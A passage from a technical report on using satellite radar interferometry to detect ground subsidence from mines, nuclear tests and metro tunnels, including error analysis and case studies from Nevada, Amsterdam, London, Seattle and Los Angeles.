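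If the water rises by 200 metres through rock with a stiffness of 5 gigapascals, the extra pressure is zero at the top and 2 megapascals at the bottom, or 1 megapascal on average. The surface would rise by about 4 centimetres (1 million pascals × 200 metres / 5 billion pascals). Rock broken by mining is softer and could rise more. The uplift develops as the workings fill, often over years, and it can extend well beyond the mine because the pumping lowered the water there as well.

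At Moulares, by contrast, Ben Hassen and colleagues suggest that flooding may have sped up the subsidence after the pumps that had kept the workings dry stopped running. Wet pillars are often weaker than dry ones. When old mining ground starts to move, the cause may therefore be returning water rather than new digging.

### The Nevada Test Site

The United States carried out nuclear tests at the Nevada Test Site, a desert area of 3,500 square kilometres north-west of Las Vegas, from 1951 to 1992. ERS-1 began taking images shortly before the last few tests. Because the dry ground keeps its coherence for years and the date, place and depth of the explosions were known, the site was an unusually good place to test what radar could detect.

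Vincent, Larsen and colleagues (2003), in *New signatures of underground nuclear tests revealed by satellite radar interferometry*, found that the ground had sunk into bowls 1 to 2 kilometres across and one to several centimetres deep, whether or not the explosion had left a crater. Some of the sinking happened at the time of the explosions, and some continued for months to years afterwards at rates that depended on the local rock and groundwater.

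The JUNCTION test of 26 March 1992 gives the clearest example of sinking after an explosion. *Modeling Collapse Chimney and Spall Zone Settlement* (Foxall, 2000) describes the test and the images. The device exploded 622 metres under Pahute Mesa, in the north-west of the site, and the cavity it made collapsed 29 hours later. The collapse did not reach the surface, so it left no crater. ERS-1 took the first image on 24 April, four weeks after the collapse, and the second on 18 June 1993. In those 14 months the ground sank by about 8 centimetres at the centre of an oval bowl about 2.4 kilometres long and 1.8 wide. None of this movement can have come from the explosion or from the fall of the cavity roof.

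JUNCTION may not have caused the whole bowl. A news report by Perkins places five underground tests, including JUNCTION, at the same bull's-eye, while Foxall attributes the bowl to JUNCTION alone. Foxall also notes that an interferogram of the mesa shows subsidence at the site of every test there since 1990. If earlier explosions contributed, 8 centimetres is too high a figure for a single one.

Two smaller tests, GALENA and DIVIDER, took place at Yucca Flat between the dates of the images. Their seismic magnitudes were 3.9 and 4.4, and their yields were below 20 kilotons. Radar detected the ground movement even though both were buried deeper than explosions of their size needed to be. A single pair of images records only the total movement, so it cannot show how much of the sinking happened after the explosions rather than during them. Foxall thinks a significant part happened afterward.

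Cong, Gutjahr and colleagues (2007), in *Measurement of Surface Displacement caused by underground nuclear Explosions*, also studied the Nevada site, using ERS data. They found large areas of subsidence and determined the position, shape and depth of the deformation. Only a few tests took place late enough for ERS to have imaged the site both before and after, so for the rest they relied on settling that occurred after the tests.

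### Why explosions from the 1960s still showed

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Monitoring Earth's Subsurface from Space* (2005) includes a map of ground that was still sinking between 1992 and 1996. The map marks recent tests and some of the largest or deepest tests from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s. According to Perkins, the radar detected continuing subsidence over tests conducted in the late 1960s, more than two decades before ERS-1 was launched.

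An underground nuclear explosion first opens a cavity, which Foxall estimates at about 60 metres in radius for the JUNCTION test. When the roof collapses, blocks fall in and the empty space moves upward, leaving a column of rubble called a chimney. If the chimney reaches the surface, a crater forms. The fallen blocks fit together badly, so this large volume of rubble settles slowly as the gaps between them close.

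But a chimney is too narrow to explain the bowls. Foxall puts the JUNCTION chimney at less than 100 metres in radius and the shattered zone around the explosion at roughly 300, while the bowl extends 900 to 1,200 metres from its centre. The proposed explanation is spalling. The shock wave travels up from the explosion as a pulse of compression and reflects off the surface as a pulse of tension. Rock is weak in tension, so the upper layers break loose, rise briefly and fall back. They no longer fit together as they did, which leaves a wide, shallow zone of slightly opened rock.

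Foxall tested this idea by calculating the surface movement from three different sources and adjusting each to fit the data as well as possible:

| Source of the settling | Size and depth | Closure assumed | Fit to the JUNCTION bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the top of the chimney | 150 m across, 300 m deep | 70 cm | Poor |
| Shattered rock around the explosion | 600 m across, 620 m deep | 22 cm | Poor |
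| Spalled rock near the surface | Up to 1.2 km from the centre, at most 270 m deep | Less than 0.1% of the zone's volume | Good |

The spall model had an advantage because it had more adjustable parameters. Foxall divided the zone into three layers, tuned how much each one closed, and shifted the top layer sideways by 100 to 200 metres to match the lopsided bowl. Foxall calls the model speculative. The mismatch in width is harder to dismiss, because neither of the narrower sources reproduces the bowl's width even with its best-fitting closure.

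The settling probably lasts so long because the blocks creep past one another under their own weight. Water seeping through the cracks may help by weakening the rock, or, as Paul Vincent of Livermore told Perkins, by dissolving the rough edges that hold the pieces apart. Vincent also thought that later explosions nearby had shaken older rubble and made it settle further.

Because the ground settles slowly, radar can detect the movement without an image from before the event. Livermore suggests that seismic stations could detect a suspicious tremor and that radar images taken afterwards could locate its source to within 100 metres. Foxall warns that a mine collapse of similar size could produce much the same pattern of sinking. Steep mountains also complicated later radar surveys of North Korea's test site.

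### What a supported hall lacks

These cases all involve far more lost volume than a well-built hall would produce. If the JUNCTION bowl is roughly a cone 8 centimetres deep, about 90,000 cubic metres were lost underground during the 14 months. The same estimate for Moulares gives about 30,000 cubic metres. A hall 125 metres long with the largest cross-section of the Stepney Green caverns, 180 square metres, would have a volume of 22,500 cubic metres. Even if it caved in completely, the volume of the dip at the surface could hardly be larger than that.

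Longwall mining causes even greater volume loss. Mining a 2.5-metre seam from a panel 250 metres wide and a kilometre long removes 625,000 cubic metres of coal, and the miners then let the roof fall. In contrast, the builders of an underground hall for expensive machines would bolt the rock, spray it with concrete and repair it if it moved.

Livermore was more hopeful about finding tunnels and other underground facilities. Its 2005 article says the empty space often makes the surface subside, for example by 1 centimetre over an area one to several kilometres wide. ERS data could reveal subsidence of that size in a dry desert. But a cone 1 centimetre deep and 1 kilometre across has a volume of about 2,600 cubic metres, nearly 12% of the volume of the hall just described. The hall would lose 16 cubic metres if it lost the same share of its cross-section as the 12-metre tunnel in good granite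 calculated earlier, about 0.07%.

Livermore's simulations of tunnels and cavities assume a partial collapse, which the builders of an underground hall would try to prevent. Even if drainage caused a wide bowl of subsidence above an intact hall, an analyst would have to find it without a seismic signal like those from JUNCTION and Solvay, because careful digging does not produce a magnitude 5 tremor.

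## Measuring millimetres with long series of images

The early surveys of mines and nuclear test sites mostly relied on single pairs of images and measured movements of several centimetres. Damp air on either date could produce a false movement as large, so analysts could not reliably measure sinking of a few millimetres a year. By the late 1990s, the ERS satellites had imaged many cities dozens of times, and Italian researchers developed two ways of analysing a whole series at once. Over a long series, errors that vary randomly from date to date partly cancel out, while steady movement adds up.

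### Persistent scatterers

A persistent scatterer is a point, often on a building or bare rock, that reflects radar steadily for years. Ferretti, Prati and Rocca (2000), in *Nonlinear Subsidence Rate Estimation Using Permanent Scatterers in Differential SAR Interferometry*, tracked such points in Pomona, a Californian city where the ground was sinking. They used 41 ERS images taken between June 1992 and January 1999, and paired the image of 6 April 1996 with each of the others to make 40 interferograms.

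Some of these pairs had baselines of about 1,100 metres. On ordinary ground, such a large change in viewing angle scrambles the phase, because the echoes from the thousands of small reflectors in a pixel add up differently. The phase changes much less if a single small, bright reflector dominates the pixel.

The first step is to find these pixels, usually by looking for steady brightness. A common test divides the standard deviation of a pixel's amplitude by its mean. For a bright reflector against a weak, random background, this ratio is roughly the phase noise in radians. Staniewicz, Mirzaee and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Real-Time InSAR Phase Estimation for Large-Scale Surface Displacement Monitoring*, accept pixels with a ratio below 0.2, equivalent to about 0.9 millimetres of noise in C-band. At Pomona, the first search found only about three usable points per square kilometre.

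Next, the software compares neighbouring points, which at Pomona were less than 1 kilometre apart. The phase difference between two points in each interferogram is approximately:

Δφ = (4π / λ) × [v × t + h × B / (R sin θ)] + remainder

Here v is the difference in line-of-sight velocity between the points, t is the time since the common image, h is the error in their height difference, B is the baseline, R is the distance to the satellite and θ is the angle of view from the vertical. Because the effect of a height error depends on the baseline and the effect of steady movement depends on the date, a set of images with varied baselines and dates can separate the two.

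The software tries many combinations of v and h, and gives each a score for how well it predicts the measured phases:

γ = | average of exp(i × (measured phase − predicted phase)) |

A perfect match scores 1 and random phases score close to 0. Ferretti and colleagues kept pairs of points that scored above 0.75. This step also solves most of the problem of counting cycles. Two points whose velocities differ by 2 centimetres a year move about 13 centimetres relative to each other over the Pomona series, which is more than four cycles in C-band. After the software subtracts the steady movement and the height error, the remainder only has to be less than half a cycle.

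The remainder contains atmospheric delay, unsteady movement and noise. Atmospheric delay varies smoothly across the ground but changes randomly between dates, while ground movement usually develops gradually. Ferretti and colleagues therefore smoothed each point's history with a 300-day filter and treated the smooth part as possible movement. They averaged the rest within squares of 2 by 2 kilometres to estimate the atmospheric delay on each date. The typical size of the estimated delays ranged from 0.25 to 1.35 radians, or about 1 to 6 millimetres of apparent movement. After subtracting these delays, the team recalculated the movement of every pixel and found more persistent scatterers.

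The resulting velocities are still relative to the chosen reference point, but a network of satellite positioning stations, such as GPS receivers, can tie them to a wider frame. The European Environment Agency's *European Ground Motion Service* (2022) describes such a product, which uses a model built from positioning data.

At Pomona, some points moved 20 centimetres away from the satellite over the whole period and others moved 6 centimetres towards it. The results were much cleaner than those from one of the best single image pairs, which spanned nearly five years and had a baseline of only 6 metres. But the team had no ground measurements to check the results against.

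### The small-baseline method

Persistent scatterers are scarce on open ground, where most pixels contain many small reflectors and lose coherence over time. Berardino, Fornaro and colleagues (2002) presented the small-baseline method (SBAS) in *A new Algorithm for Surface Deformation Monitoring based on Small Baseline Differential SAR Interferograms*. The method uses only image pairs with a small orbital separation, and analysts usually limit the time between the images as well. Berardino and colleagues tested it on ERS images of Naples and the nearby Campi Flegrei volcano from 1992 to 2000.

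The software averages neighbouring pixels in each interferogram to reduce noise, unwraps the phase and then combines the pairs into one movement history. Ma, Haghshenas Haghighi and Motagh (2026), in *Evaluating Ground Deformation in Low-Coherence Agricultural Areas Using Multi-Temporal InSAR Analysis*, write the calculation as a set of linear equations:

Δφ = Aφ + ε

The list Δφ contains the measured phase differences, φ contains the unknown phase on each date, and ε contains the errors. Each row of the table A has −1 for the first image of a pair, +1 for the second, and zeros elsewhere.

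Suppose one image pair gives 3 millimetres of sinking between dates 1 and 2, another gives 4 millimetres between dates 2 and 3, and a third gives 8 millimetres between dates 1 and 3 instead of 7. If all three pairs are equally reliable, least squares spreads the 1-millimetre disagreement evenly among them. The estimated sinking since date 1 is then 3.3 millimetres at date 2 and 7.7 millimetres at date 3. With more pairs, the analyst can give less weight to the noisier ones.

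Sometimes no usable pair connects two groups of images. Analysts then use singular value decomposition to find the smallest solution that fits the data. This works well if the groups overlap in time, since each helps fill the gaps in the other. But if one group ends before the next begins, no interferogram measures the movement in between, and a short excavation in that period could go unrecorded.

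Once the histories are complete, the software filters out atmospheric effects in space and time, much as in the persistent scatterer method. Averaging pixels can blur a narrow trough, so Lanari, Berardino and Sansosti (2002) added a second stage in *A new algorithm for monitoring localized deformation phenomena based on small baseline*. They first estimated atmospheric effects and large-scale movement from averaged images, then looked for the remaining movement of single buildings and rocks at full resolution.

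### Combining both kinds of ground

In 2011, the SqueeSAR method combined persistent scatterers with distributed scatterers, which are patches of similar pixels, such as bare soil or gravel, where no single reflector dominates. The software averages the phase difference over each patch for every possible pair of images, which means 19,900 pairs for a series of 200. These averages do not agree perfectly, so in a step called phase linking, the software looks for one phase per date that best fits them all, giving more weight to coherent pairs. The final map uses single points where they are steady enough and patches elsewhere.

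Recent work aims to keep such calculations manageable as archives grow. Normally, the software has to recalculate everything for each new image. *Sequential Covariance Fitting for InSAR Phase Linking* (2025) addresses this problem. Staniewicz and colleagues process 15 images at a time and compress each batch into one summary image, which they include in the next batch. Their system can update a map within hours of a new image and has produced more than 170,000 maps of ground displacement across North America.

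Splitting the series can also improve accuracy. In a simulation with 60 images whose coherence decayed with a time constant of 60 days, processing all the images together gave the largest errors. Pairs taken far apart in time contained only noise, but a limited sample of pixels made them look slightly coherent, so they still influenced the result.

The size of the patches limits how small a trough these maps can show. Staniewicz and colleagues average similar pixels within windows of about 125 by 130 metres in dry areas and up to 185 by 190 metres in dense vegetation. The trough over the 12-metre tunnel at a depth of 23 metres was only 69 metres wide. Unless the trough contains persistent scatterers, averaging it with the stable ground around it could make it nearly invisible.

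### The precision of a rate

Most studies summarise the movement of each point as a velocity, the slope of a straight line through its displacement history. Fattahi and Amelung (2015), in *InSAR bias and uncertainty due to the systematic and stochastic tropospheric delay*, give the error of this slope when the noise on each date is independent:

σv = σd / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here σd is the noise in one displacement measurement relative to the reference, tᵢ is the date of each image and t̄ is the average date. If N images are evenly spaced over T years, the sum is about N × T² / 12, so:

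σv = σd × √12 / (T × √N)

With 5 millimetres of noise, 200 images and 6 years, the error in the rate is 5 × 3.46 / (6 × 14.1), or about 0.2 millimetres a year. Halving the series to 100 images over 3 years raises the error to nearly 0.6 millimetres a year. With 33 images over one year, it is 3 millimetres a year. A long record therefore measures slow sinking very well, but digging that lasts only a few months leaves little time to measure a rate.

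A rate error of 0.2 millimetres a year does not mean that each date is accurate to 0.2 millimetres. The difference between any two dates still has an error of about 7 millimetres, because both dates contribute noise. Averaging over several dates or several points reduces the error:

| Measurement, with 5 mm of independent noise per date | Ideal error |
|---|---|
| Difference between two dates at one point | 7 mm |
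| Difference between the averages of 30 earlier and 30 later dates | 1.3 mm |
| Average over 25 points on one date | 1 mm |
| Rate at one point, from 200 dates over 6 years | 0.2 mm a year |

These errors are single standard deviations, so a cautious analyst might look for a rate at least three times the error, or 0.6 millimetres a year in the last case.

*Evaluating the Deformation Measurement Accuracy Using Low-SNR Radars for Future InSAR Missions* (2025) examines measurements from much noisier radars. Some points had velocity errors of about 5 millimetres a year, which the study proposes to correct by averaging neighbouring pixels. But averaging cannot remove an error that the pixels share. If the 25 points in the table also have a common atmospheric error of 2 millimetres, the error of their average is about 2.2 millimetres instead of 1.

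### Why real errors are larger

The formula assumes that errors are independent between images, but some persist from one image to the next. Soil may stay wet for weeks, for example, and vegetation grows over months. If each image's error has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous one, 200 images provide only as much information about the rate as about 22 independent ones. The rate error in the six-year example then triples to about 0.6 millimetres a year.

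Seasonal errors are especially troublesome in short series. If damp summer air or heat expansion makes a point appear to move 5 millimetres either side of its average position each year, it could add a false trend of up to 2.4 millimetres a year over two years, or about 0.3 over six, depending on when the series starts. Uneven dates can make this error worse. Taking more images in the same period does not help, but fitting a yearly cycle alongside the velocity can remove much of the error. *Characterizing and estimating noise in InSAR and InSAR time series with MODIS* (2013) reports seasonal biases and long gaps in the archives for much of the world.

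Velocity errors also grow with distance from the reference point. Along India's western plate boundary, Fattahi and Amelung used about seven years of images from the European satellite Envisat to estimate the error from damp air. Even after correction with a weather model, it was about 2 millimetres a year over 100 kilometres and 4 millimetres a year over 400 kilometres. Orbit errors are smaller. Fattahi and Amelung (2014), in *InSAR uncertainty due to orbital errors*, put them at about 0.2 millimetres a year per 100 kilometres across the satellite's track for Sentinel-1. A nearby reference point reduces both errors, but if it lies inside a wide bowl of drainage settlement, it sinks too, and the measurements understate the settlement.

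Processing choices can matter more than any of these errors on difficult ground. Ma and colleagues applied three small-baseline software packages to Sentinel-1 images of farmland in Golestan Province, Iran, from 2014 to 2024. All three showed the same large area of subsidence, with a maximum rate of about 13 centimetres a year, and their velocity maps correlated at 0.80 to 0.89. But at the same place, two packages typically differed by 7 to 12 millimetres a year. The packages started from different interferograms and used different rules for choosing pixels and correcting for the atmosphere. The ideal formula gives an error of 0.5 millimetres a year for 200 images over ten years, even with 20 millimetres of noise per image. Any of the packages could reveal the main subsidence, but a claimed rate of 3 millimetres a year there would need other evidence.

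The software may not flag such errors. González and Fernández (2011) pointed out that neither of the standard methods estimated its own precision, and proposed a way to calculate it.

### Checks against satellite positioning

GPS receivers provide an independent test of the radar measurements. For the maps that Staniewicz and colleagues produce, NASA's target is an error of at most 5 millimetres a year over distances of 0.1 to 50 kilometres, with four years of data. At eight sites with enough receivers, the team compared the velocity differences between pairs of GPS stations with the same differences measured by radar. All eight sites met the target, meaning that about 68% of the discrepancies were below 5 millimetres a year.

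The team also measured false movement between points on ground that was barely deforming. Ten of the eleven sites passed this test; Unimak Island in Alaska failed. Both tests used only pixels that remained reliable on at least 90% of the dates, so the results do not apply to ground the software masks out.

In favourable cases the method can measure much slower movement. At the Three Sisters volcanoes in Oregon, the ground is rising by about 3 millimetres a year above magma about 6 kilometres down. Staniewicz and colleagues tracked this uplift from 2017 to 2024 despite dense conifer forest, though they had to leave out images with winter and spring snow. Their results closely matched measurements from a GPS station. The uplift is much wider than a settlement trough, and researchers already knew where to look for it.

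Displacement measurements for single dates were much less accurate at Kilauea, a Hawaiian volcano where the ground moved by more than a metre during the 2018 eruption. Over the whole record, from 2016 to 2024, radar and GPS displacements typically differed by 9 to 34 millimetres at five stations with good coherence, and by 94 millimetres at the station nearest the collapsing crater. Errors should be smaller over a quiet city, but a good average rate still does not guarantee an accurate measurement on a particular day.

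The short distances between points over a buried hall would keep the atmospheric error small, but the settlement trough may contain only a few good points to average.

### How a steady-rate model can hide digging

A straight line describes years of slow sinking well, but most of the settlement directly caused by a tunnel can happen in about a week. Suppose a point drops 10 millimetres halfway through a six-year series and is otherwise still. The best-fitting line has a rate of 2.5 millimetres a year, which implies 15 millimetres of steady sinking over the six years. If the same drop comes six months after the start, the fitted rate is only 0.8 millimetres a year. On a map of average velocities, settlement from the excavation could therefore look like slow natural sinking or fall below the detection threshold.

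The software may also reject the point. In C-band, with no other noise, a sudden 10-millimetre drop halfway through the series scores about 0.85 against the best steady rate, which would pass the 0.75 threshold used at Pomona. A 14-millimetre drop scores only about 0.72, so the software would discard the point because of the movement the analyst wanted to find.

Larger drops can look like rises. The 20 millimetres of settlement calculated for the 12-metre tunnel is about 16 millimetres along Sentinel-1's line of sight, which is more than half of a 28-millimetre cycle. If it all happens between two images, the software would report a rise of about 12 millimetres at an isolated point. With a chain of good points across the edge of the trough, the software could count the cycles correctly.

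Ferretti and colleagues described another problem with the first version of their algorithm, which assumed that every point moved at a constant velocity. It either missed points with more complex movement or treated the unsteady part of their movement as atmospheric delay. Subtracting this false delay then made the constant-velocity model appear to fit well. The 300-day filter they used at Pomona was meant to preserve gradual changes in speed, but it can still treat sudden movement as atmospheric delay if the movement covers a wide enough area.

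That risk is small for a narrow trough. A trough 300 metres long and 100 metres wide covers less than 1% of a 2-by-2-kilometre square, so it barely affects the average from which the software estimates the atmosphere. A bowl of drainage settlement several kilometres across is at greater risk, particularly if it forms within a few weeks. If it develops over several years, the filter should keep most of it as ground movement.

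Analysts can avoid many of these problems by examining each point's full displacement history and fitting a step or a levelling-off curve as well as a straight line. With 30 images before the digging and 30 after, the ideal error of a fitted step is 1.3 millimetres, far smaller than for any single pair of images. But the points must stay coherent throughout, and construction crews often destroy that coherence around a tunnel entrance by clearing the ground or putting up new buildings.

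## Metro tunnels and station caverns

Cities are the easiest places to check whether a long series of radar images can measure a settlement trough. Buildings provide thousands of persistent scatterers per square kilometre, contractors survey the streets to within about a millimetre, and excavation dates are public. In the best cases, radar and ground surveys agree to within a few millimetres. The comparisons also show how large the errors can be when radar results are not corrected with survey data.

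### Amsterdam's North-South Line

Between 2010 and 2012, boring machines dug two 6.5-metre-diameter metro tunnels under Amsterdam. The top 10 to 13 metres of ground are mostly clay and peat. The tunnels run mainly through sand and clayey sand, with their centres 15 to 30 metres deep. *Augmented satellite InSAR for assessing short-term and long-term surface deformation* (Reinders, Hanssen and colleagues, 2021) compares TerraSAR-X images from 2009 to 2018 with the contractor's survey, which used 74 robotic instruments to track movement of the street and the buildings along it.

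Most of the settlement came within about a week of a tunnelling machine passing, and TerraSAR-X returns only every 11 days. Its wavelength is 31 millimetres, so the software will normally get the direction of movement wrong if a point moves more than 7.8 millimetres (half a phase cycle) along the satellite's line of sight between two images. At the satellite's viewing angle, that limit equals about 9 millimetres of vertical settlement.

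Reinders and colleagues used the bell-curve formula to work out which direction was right. At Churchilllaan, a street near the southern end of the line, they assumed a volume loss of 0.5%, give or take 0.25 percentage points. That gave a predicted settlement of 10 millimetres for the first tunnel, with a standard deviation of 5, so the movement had about a 55% chance of exceeding the limit. They then processed two points above the tunnel with three different cycle counts. One full cycle is about 18 millimetres of vertical movement at this angle, so the same phase allowed three answers:

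| Cycle count | Vertical movement | Distance from the predicted 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle towards the satellite | 10 mm rise | 4.1 standard deviations |
| No extra cycle | 8 mm drop | 0.4 standard deviations |
| One cycle away from the satellite | 26 mm drop | 3.3 standard deviations |

They chose the 8-millimetre drop, and the street survey confirmed it.

The prediction could be rough because the three answers were far apart, but it required knowing that a tunnel had passed, roughly when it had passed and how deep it was. Without that information, an analyst would normally read a drop of 8 millimetres correctly but a drop of 10 millimetres as a rise of about 8.

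Usable points were scarce where the ground moved most. The trough extended at most 22 metres either side of the tunnels, and the buildings at its edges provided plenty of points. In the middle of the street, construction and other activity destroyed the coherence, and there were enough points to outline the trough only at junctions with other streets.

The radar record also covered a period before the contractor's survey, which began about two months before a boring machine arrived. In late 2010, about six months before boring reached Churchilllaan, the ground there started sinking faster, just after contractors had pumped dry two emergency shafts about 30 metres deep. Reinders and colleagues think that water then leaked through the shaft walls and the surrounding soil slowly compressed. The faster sinking gradually eased but lasted for about six years. At Van Ostadestraat, a street on the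 line with no shafts, the trough did not deepen or widen after the boring, and the ground returned to its earlier steady rate of sinking. In this part of Amsterdam, the leaking shafts therefore probably affected the ground for longer than the tunnels did.

The survey measurements were also open to doubt. In February 2012 they showed the street rising at both places, while the radar showed no rise at a point in Churchilllaan and only a small one at a point in Van Ostadestraat. A hard frost that month may have lifted the ground, or something may have disturbed the survey's reference point. Reinders and colleagues could not tell which.

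### Crossrail

Crossrail was a test of radar over a much longer route. From May 2012, machines bored 21 kilometres of twin tunnels under London, each 7.2 metres in diameter and up to 40 metres deep. In the central section they passed through London Clay and the more varied Lambeth Group beneath it. *Integrated InSAR monitoring and structural assessment of tunnelling-induced building deformations* (Macchiarulo, Milillo and colleagues, 2021) reports an average volume loss of 0.7%, which would lower the street by about 8 millimetres over a single tunnel 30 metres down. In several places the contractors injected grout to limit the settlement, which left less movement for the radar to detect.

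*Correlation study between in-situ auscultation and satellite interferometry* (Garcia Robles, Black and Salvá Gomar, 2016) analyses 38 images taken between April 2011 and August 2013 by COSMO-SkyMed, a group of Italian X-band satellites. It compares the results with levelling and robotic surveys that had a specified accuracy of 1 millimetre. Near North Audley Street in Mayfair, the ground dropped by 5 to 6 millimetres in March 2013. A building at Whitechapel sank by 10 millimetres, gradually on one side from September 2012 and abruptly on the other in June 2013. In Soho Square, both methods recorded a sudden rise that lasted less than a month. These are selected examples, and the agreement may have been weaker elsewhere.

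Pumping groundwater also moved the surface. Around the Limmo shaft in east London, the ground was stable until January 2012, sank until September, then rose until December. It started sinking again in April 2013.

A straight line is a poor fit for ground movement that varies over time, so Garcia Robles and colleagues compared how clean the phase is in each area with how well a steady rate fits it. Where the phase is clean but the fit is poor, the ground has probably moved unevenly over time. They left those areas out when estimating the atmospheric delay, to avoid subtracting real movement. An analyst could use the same comparison to find places in an archive where the ground moved suddenly.

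Crossrail's later radar monitoring used TerraSAR-X, with an image every 11 days from August 2013. *The use of InSAR (Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar) to complement control* (González Martí, Nevard and Sanchez, 2017) describes several occasions when the monitoring failed. Two boring machines passed between Whitechapel and Liverpool Street, one in December 2014 and the other in February 2015, and the ground settled by around 10 millimetres. One group of radar points recorded both drops correctly. In another group 90 metres away, in the same position above the tunnels, the second drop appeared as a rise and seemed to cancel out the first. At Farringdon, crews enlarged a tunnel in August 2014 and the ground sank by 10 to 20 millimetres, which the software also miscalculated.

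González Martí and colleagues put the limit at 15 millimetres of movement between images, which is a full cycle and twice the limit used in Amsterdam. Drops of only 10 millimetres caused errors because they exceeded the lower limit of 7.5 millimetres.

The team corrected these errors by hand, using levelling results or more reliable radar points nearby. This took so long that they did not review the whole dataset in detail, and some errors remained. Analysts studying a secret excavation would not have levelling results to correct such errors.

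Coverage was uneven too. Macchiarulo and colleagues used 72 COSMO-SkyMed images from 2011 to 2015 and found no persistent scatterer on 26% of the buildings they examined. About 56% had at least three points, the minimum the team needed to estimate how a building had bent. The number of points also depends on the selection rules. *Integrating InSAR time series into the city scale assessment* gives a density of about 9,000 points per square kilometre for the same 72 images, while Garcia Robles and colleagues obtained 24,800 from 38 images.

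Even where the measurements were good, Crossrail was sometimes not the cause of the movement. Near Whitechapel Underground station, two radar points sank by about 9 millimetres a year, close to the 8 millimetres a year that instruments had recorded on the tracks. But the tracks had been sinking since at least March 2012, before any Crossrail work that could have affected them. González Martí and colleagues suggest the track ballast or the local geology as the cause. An analyst who knew only about the new tunnel nearby could easily have attributed the sinking to it.

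Between July and October 2015, the ground from Paddington to Canary Wharf seemed to rise in the radar data, even in places far from the works. Levelling did not show this rise, and González Martí and colleagues conclude that this was because the levelling benchmarks had risen too. That may be right, but the radar data would show the same rise if the radar's reference point had sunk.

In a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Using InSAR to identify potential geotechnical hazards for tideway east*, Scoular tested radar from several satellites against ground surveys over two later London tunnels. Agreement was generally strong, and better where the ground had moved further, as one would expect from a method with a few millimetres of noise. Results from large troughs are therefore weak evidence of how well radar measures small ones.

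### Seattle's rescue shaft

In Seattle, pumping groundwater to repair a tunnel boring machine caused far more ground movement than the boring had. The machine, nicknamed Bertha, was 17.5 metres in diameter and was digging a road tunnel to replace the Alaskan Way Viaduct. It started in July 2013 and had dug 311 metres when it broke down that December. To reach it, crews dug a shaft 24 metres wide and 37 metres deep through fill and glacial deposits, in which layers of clay separate water-bearing sand and gravel.

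The crews first had to lower the groundwater. They started pumping from shallow wells in October 2014, then turned on four wells 61 metres deep on 8 November. The deep wells drew 3,500 to 4,100 cubic metres a day, more than four times as much as all the shallow wells combined.

Eppler and Kubanski (2015), in *Subsidence monitoring of the Seattle viaduct tunnelling project*, used 79 high-resolution images taken between June 2012 and February 2015 by RADARSAT-2, a Canadian C-band satellite. The images came from two viewing directions, with 24 days between images in each. They modelled each point's movement as the sum of a steady rate, an extra rate beginning on 1 November 2014, and a response to air temperature, because buildings expand in warm weather. The extra movement was concentrated in a bowl of about 1 square kilometre around the shaft. Over the whole period, the ground there sank by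 up to 35 millimetres and moved sideways by up to 15 millimetres.

Eppler and Kubanski picked the date of 1 November after looking at the measurements, so the good fit is not independent proof that the pumping was responsible, but ground surveys support the timing. ENR's *Bertha access pit area showing signs of settlement* reported in December 2014 that surveyors had found about an inch (25 millimetres) of settlement both near the pit and on the viaduct, apparently within the previous month. A draft state map described in GeoPrac's *Alaskan Way Viaduct Settles after Bertha TBM Access Pit Dewatering* (2014) showed settlement of up to almost 1.5 inches (38 millimetres).

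The radar study gives no separate figure for settlement from the boring. If the volume loss was 1%, the first 311 metres of tunnel would have produced a trough of roughly 750 cubic metres. A cone 35 millimetres deep covering 1 square kilometre has a volume of nearly 12,000 cubic metres, about 16 times as much.

The ground continued to move long after the repair. Wnuk, Zhou and Gutierrez (2024), in *Tunneling- and dewatering-induced rapid differential ground rebound and delayed subsidence*, measured the movement until October 2019 using 275 Sentinel-1 images from three tracks. After crews turned off the last wells in January 2016, the water returned and the ground rose, at one point by nearly 30 millimetres in seven months. For about six weeks it rose at a rate of 17 centimetres a year.

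The ground rebounded unevenly. Sand and gravel expand again when the water pressure recovers, while clay stays mostly compressed. One place that had sunk by more than 30 millimetres hardly rose, and the vertical movement of places less than 100 metres apart differed by more than 20 millimetres.

A second, slower movement spread over about 20 square kilometres. The water level in a deep well at a steam plant, 850 metres from the shaft, fell by more than 7.5 metres within two months after deep pumping began. The surface there began to sink only in April 2015, five months after the pumping started, and sank 24 millimetres in four years. Wnuk and colleagues attribute the delay to the time clay takes to drain. In some places the sinking continued for more than three years after the last pump stopped, and it reached as much as 30 millimetres.

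The Sentinel-1 results closely resembled those from RADARSAT-2 and broadly matched measurements from a GPS station, apart from some seasonal differences. The cause of the slow, wide sinking is less certain than the measurement. The link to the pumping rests largely on the timing and the fall in groundwater. Two reports released by state officials attributed even the settlement near the pit partly to natural settlement and pumping for other construction projects, according to the Daily Journal of Commerce.

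A similar bowl over a secret excavation would be large enough for radar to detect, but it would show only roughly where the excavation was. In Seattle the sinking was not centred on the shaft and extended to the south-east, and the ground that sank most did not later rise most. The pattern depended on the thickness of the clay. An analyst could have inferred that someone was pumping water under this part of the city, but not which block the shaft was on.

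### The Los Angeles cavern

Under downtown Los Angeles, crews dug a cavern 90 metres long, 17.7 metres wide and 11 metres high, where metro trains can cross from one track to the other. A box of that size has a volume of about 17,500 cubic metres, which makes the cavern the closest match among these cases to a hall for computers. Its roof is only about 15 metres below the surface, under a few metres of fill and sand and then weathered siltstone, a weak rock.

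Crews dug the cavern in stages from 30 May 2018 to 14 March 2019, supporting the ground with sprayed concrete. They had already bored two 6.7-metre tunnels along the route, and other crews were finishing an open pit for a station next to the cavern. Survey points above the cavern, measured to within 0.7 millimetres, settled 18 millimetres between June 2018 and February 2019.

*Mapping Urban Excavation Induced Deformation in 3D via Multiplatform InSAR Time-Series* (Wnuk, Zhou and Gutierrez, 2021) combines 151 Sentinel-1 images from three tracks, 25 COSMO-SkyMed images, and L-band images from UAVSAR, a NASA airborne radar. The aircraft can fly east or west and look north or south, so it measures the northward movement that satellites mostly miss. It visited the site only twice during the digging, in November 2018 and February 2019, collecting images from both directions each time.

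The team mapped movement of up to 25 millimetres vertically and 17 millimetres horizontally over an area of about 200 by 150 metres. Some of this movement, around the station and beyond the ends of the cavern, lay outside the survey network and had not been identified before. The horizontal movement pointed inward, as expected around a settling area, although the north-south component was noisy.

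On average, the vertical results were within 5 millimetres of the ground survey, but 5 millimetres is more than a quarter of the settlement that the surveyors measured. The largest consistent error was over the middle of the cavern, where the radar showed too little settlement and at times showed the ground rising while the surveyors recorded steady sinking. Only Sentinel-1 had persistent scatterers there, and it had only a few.

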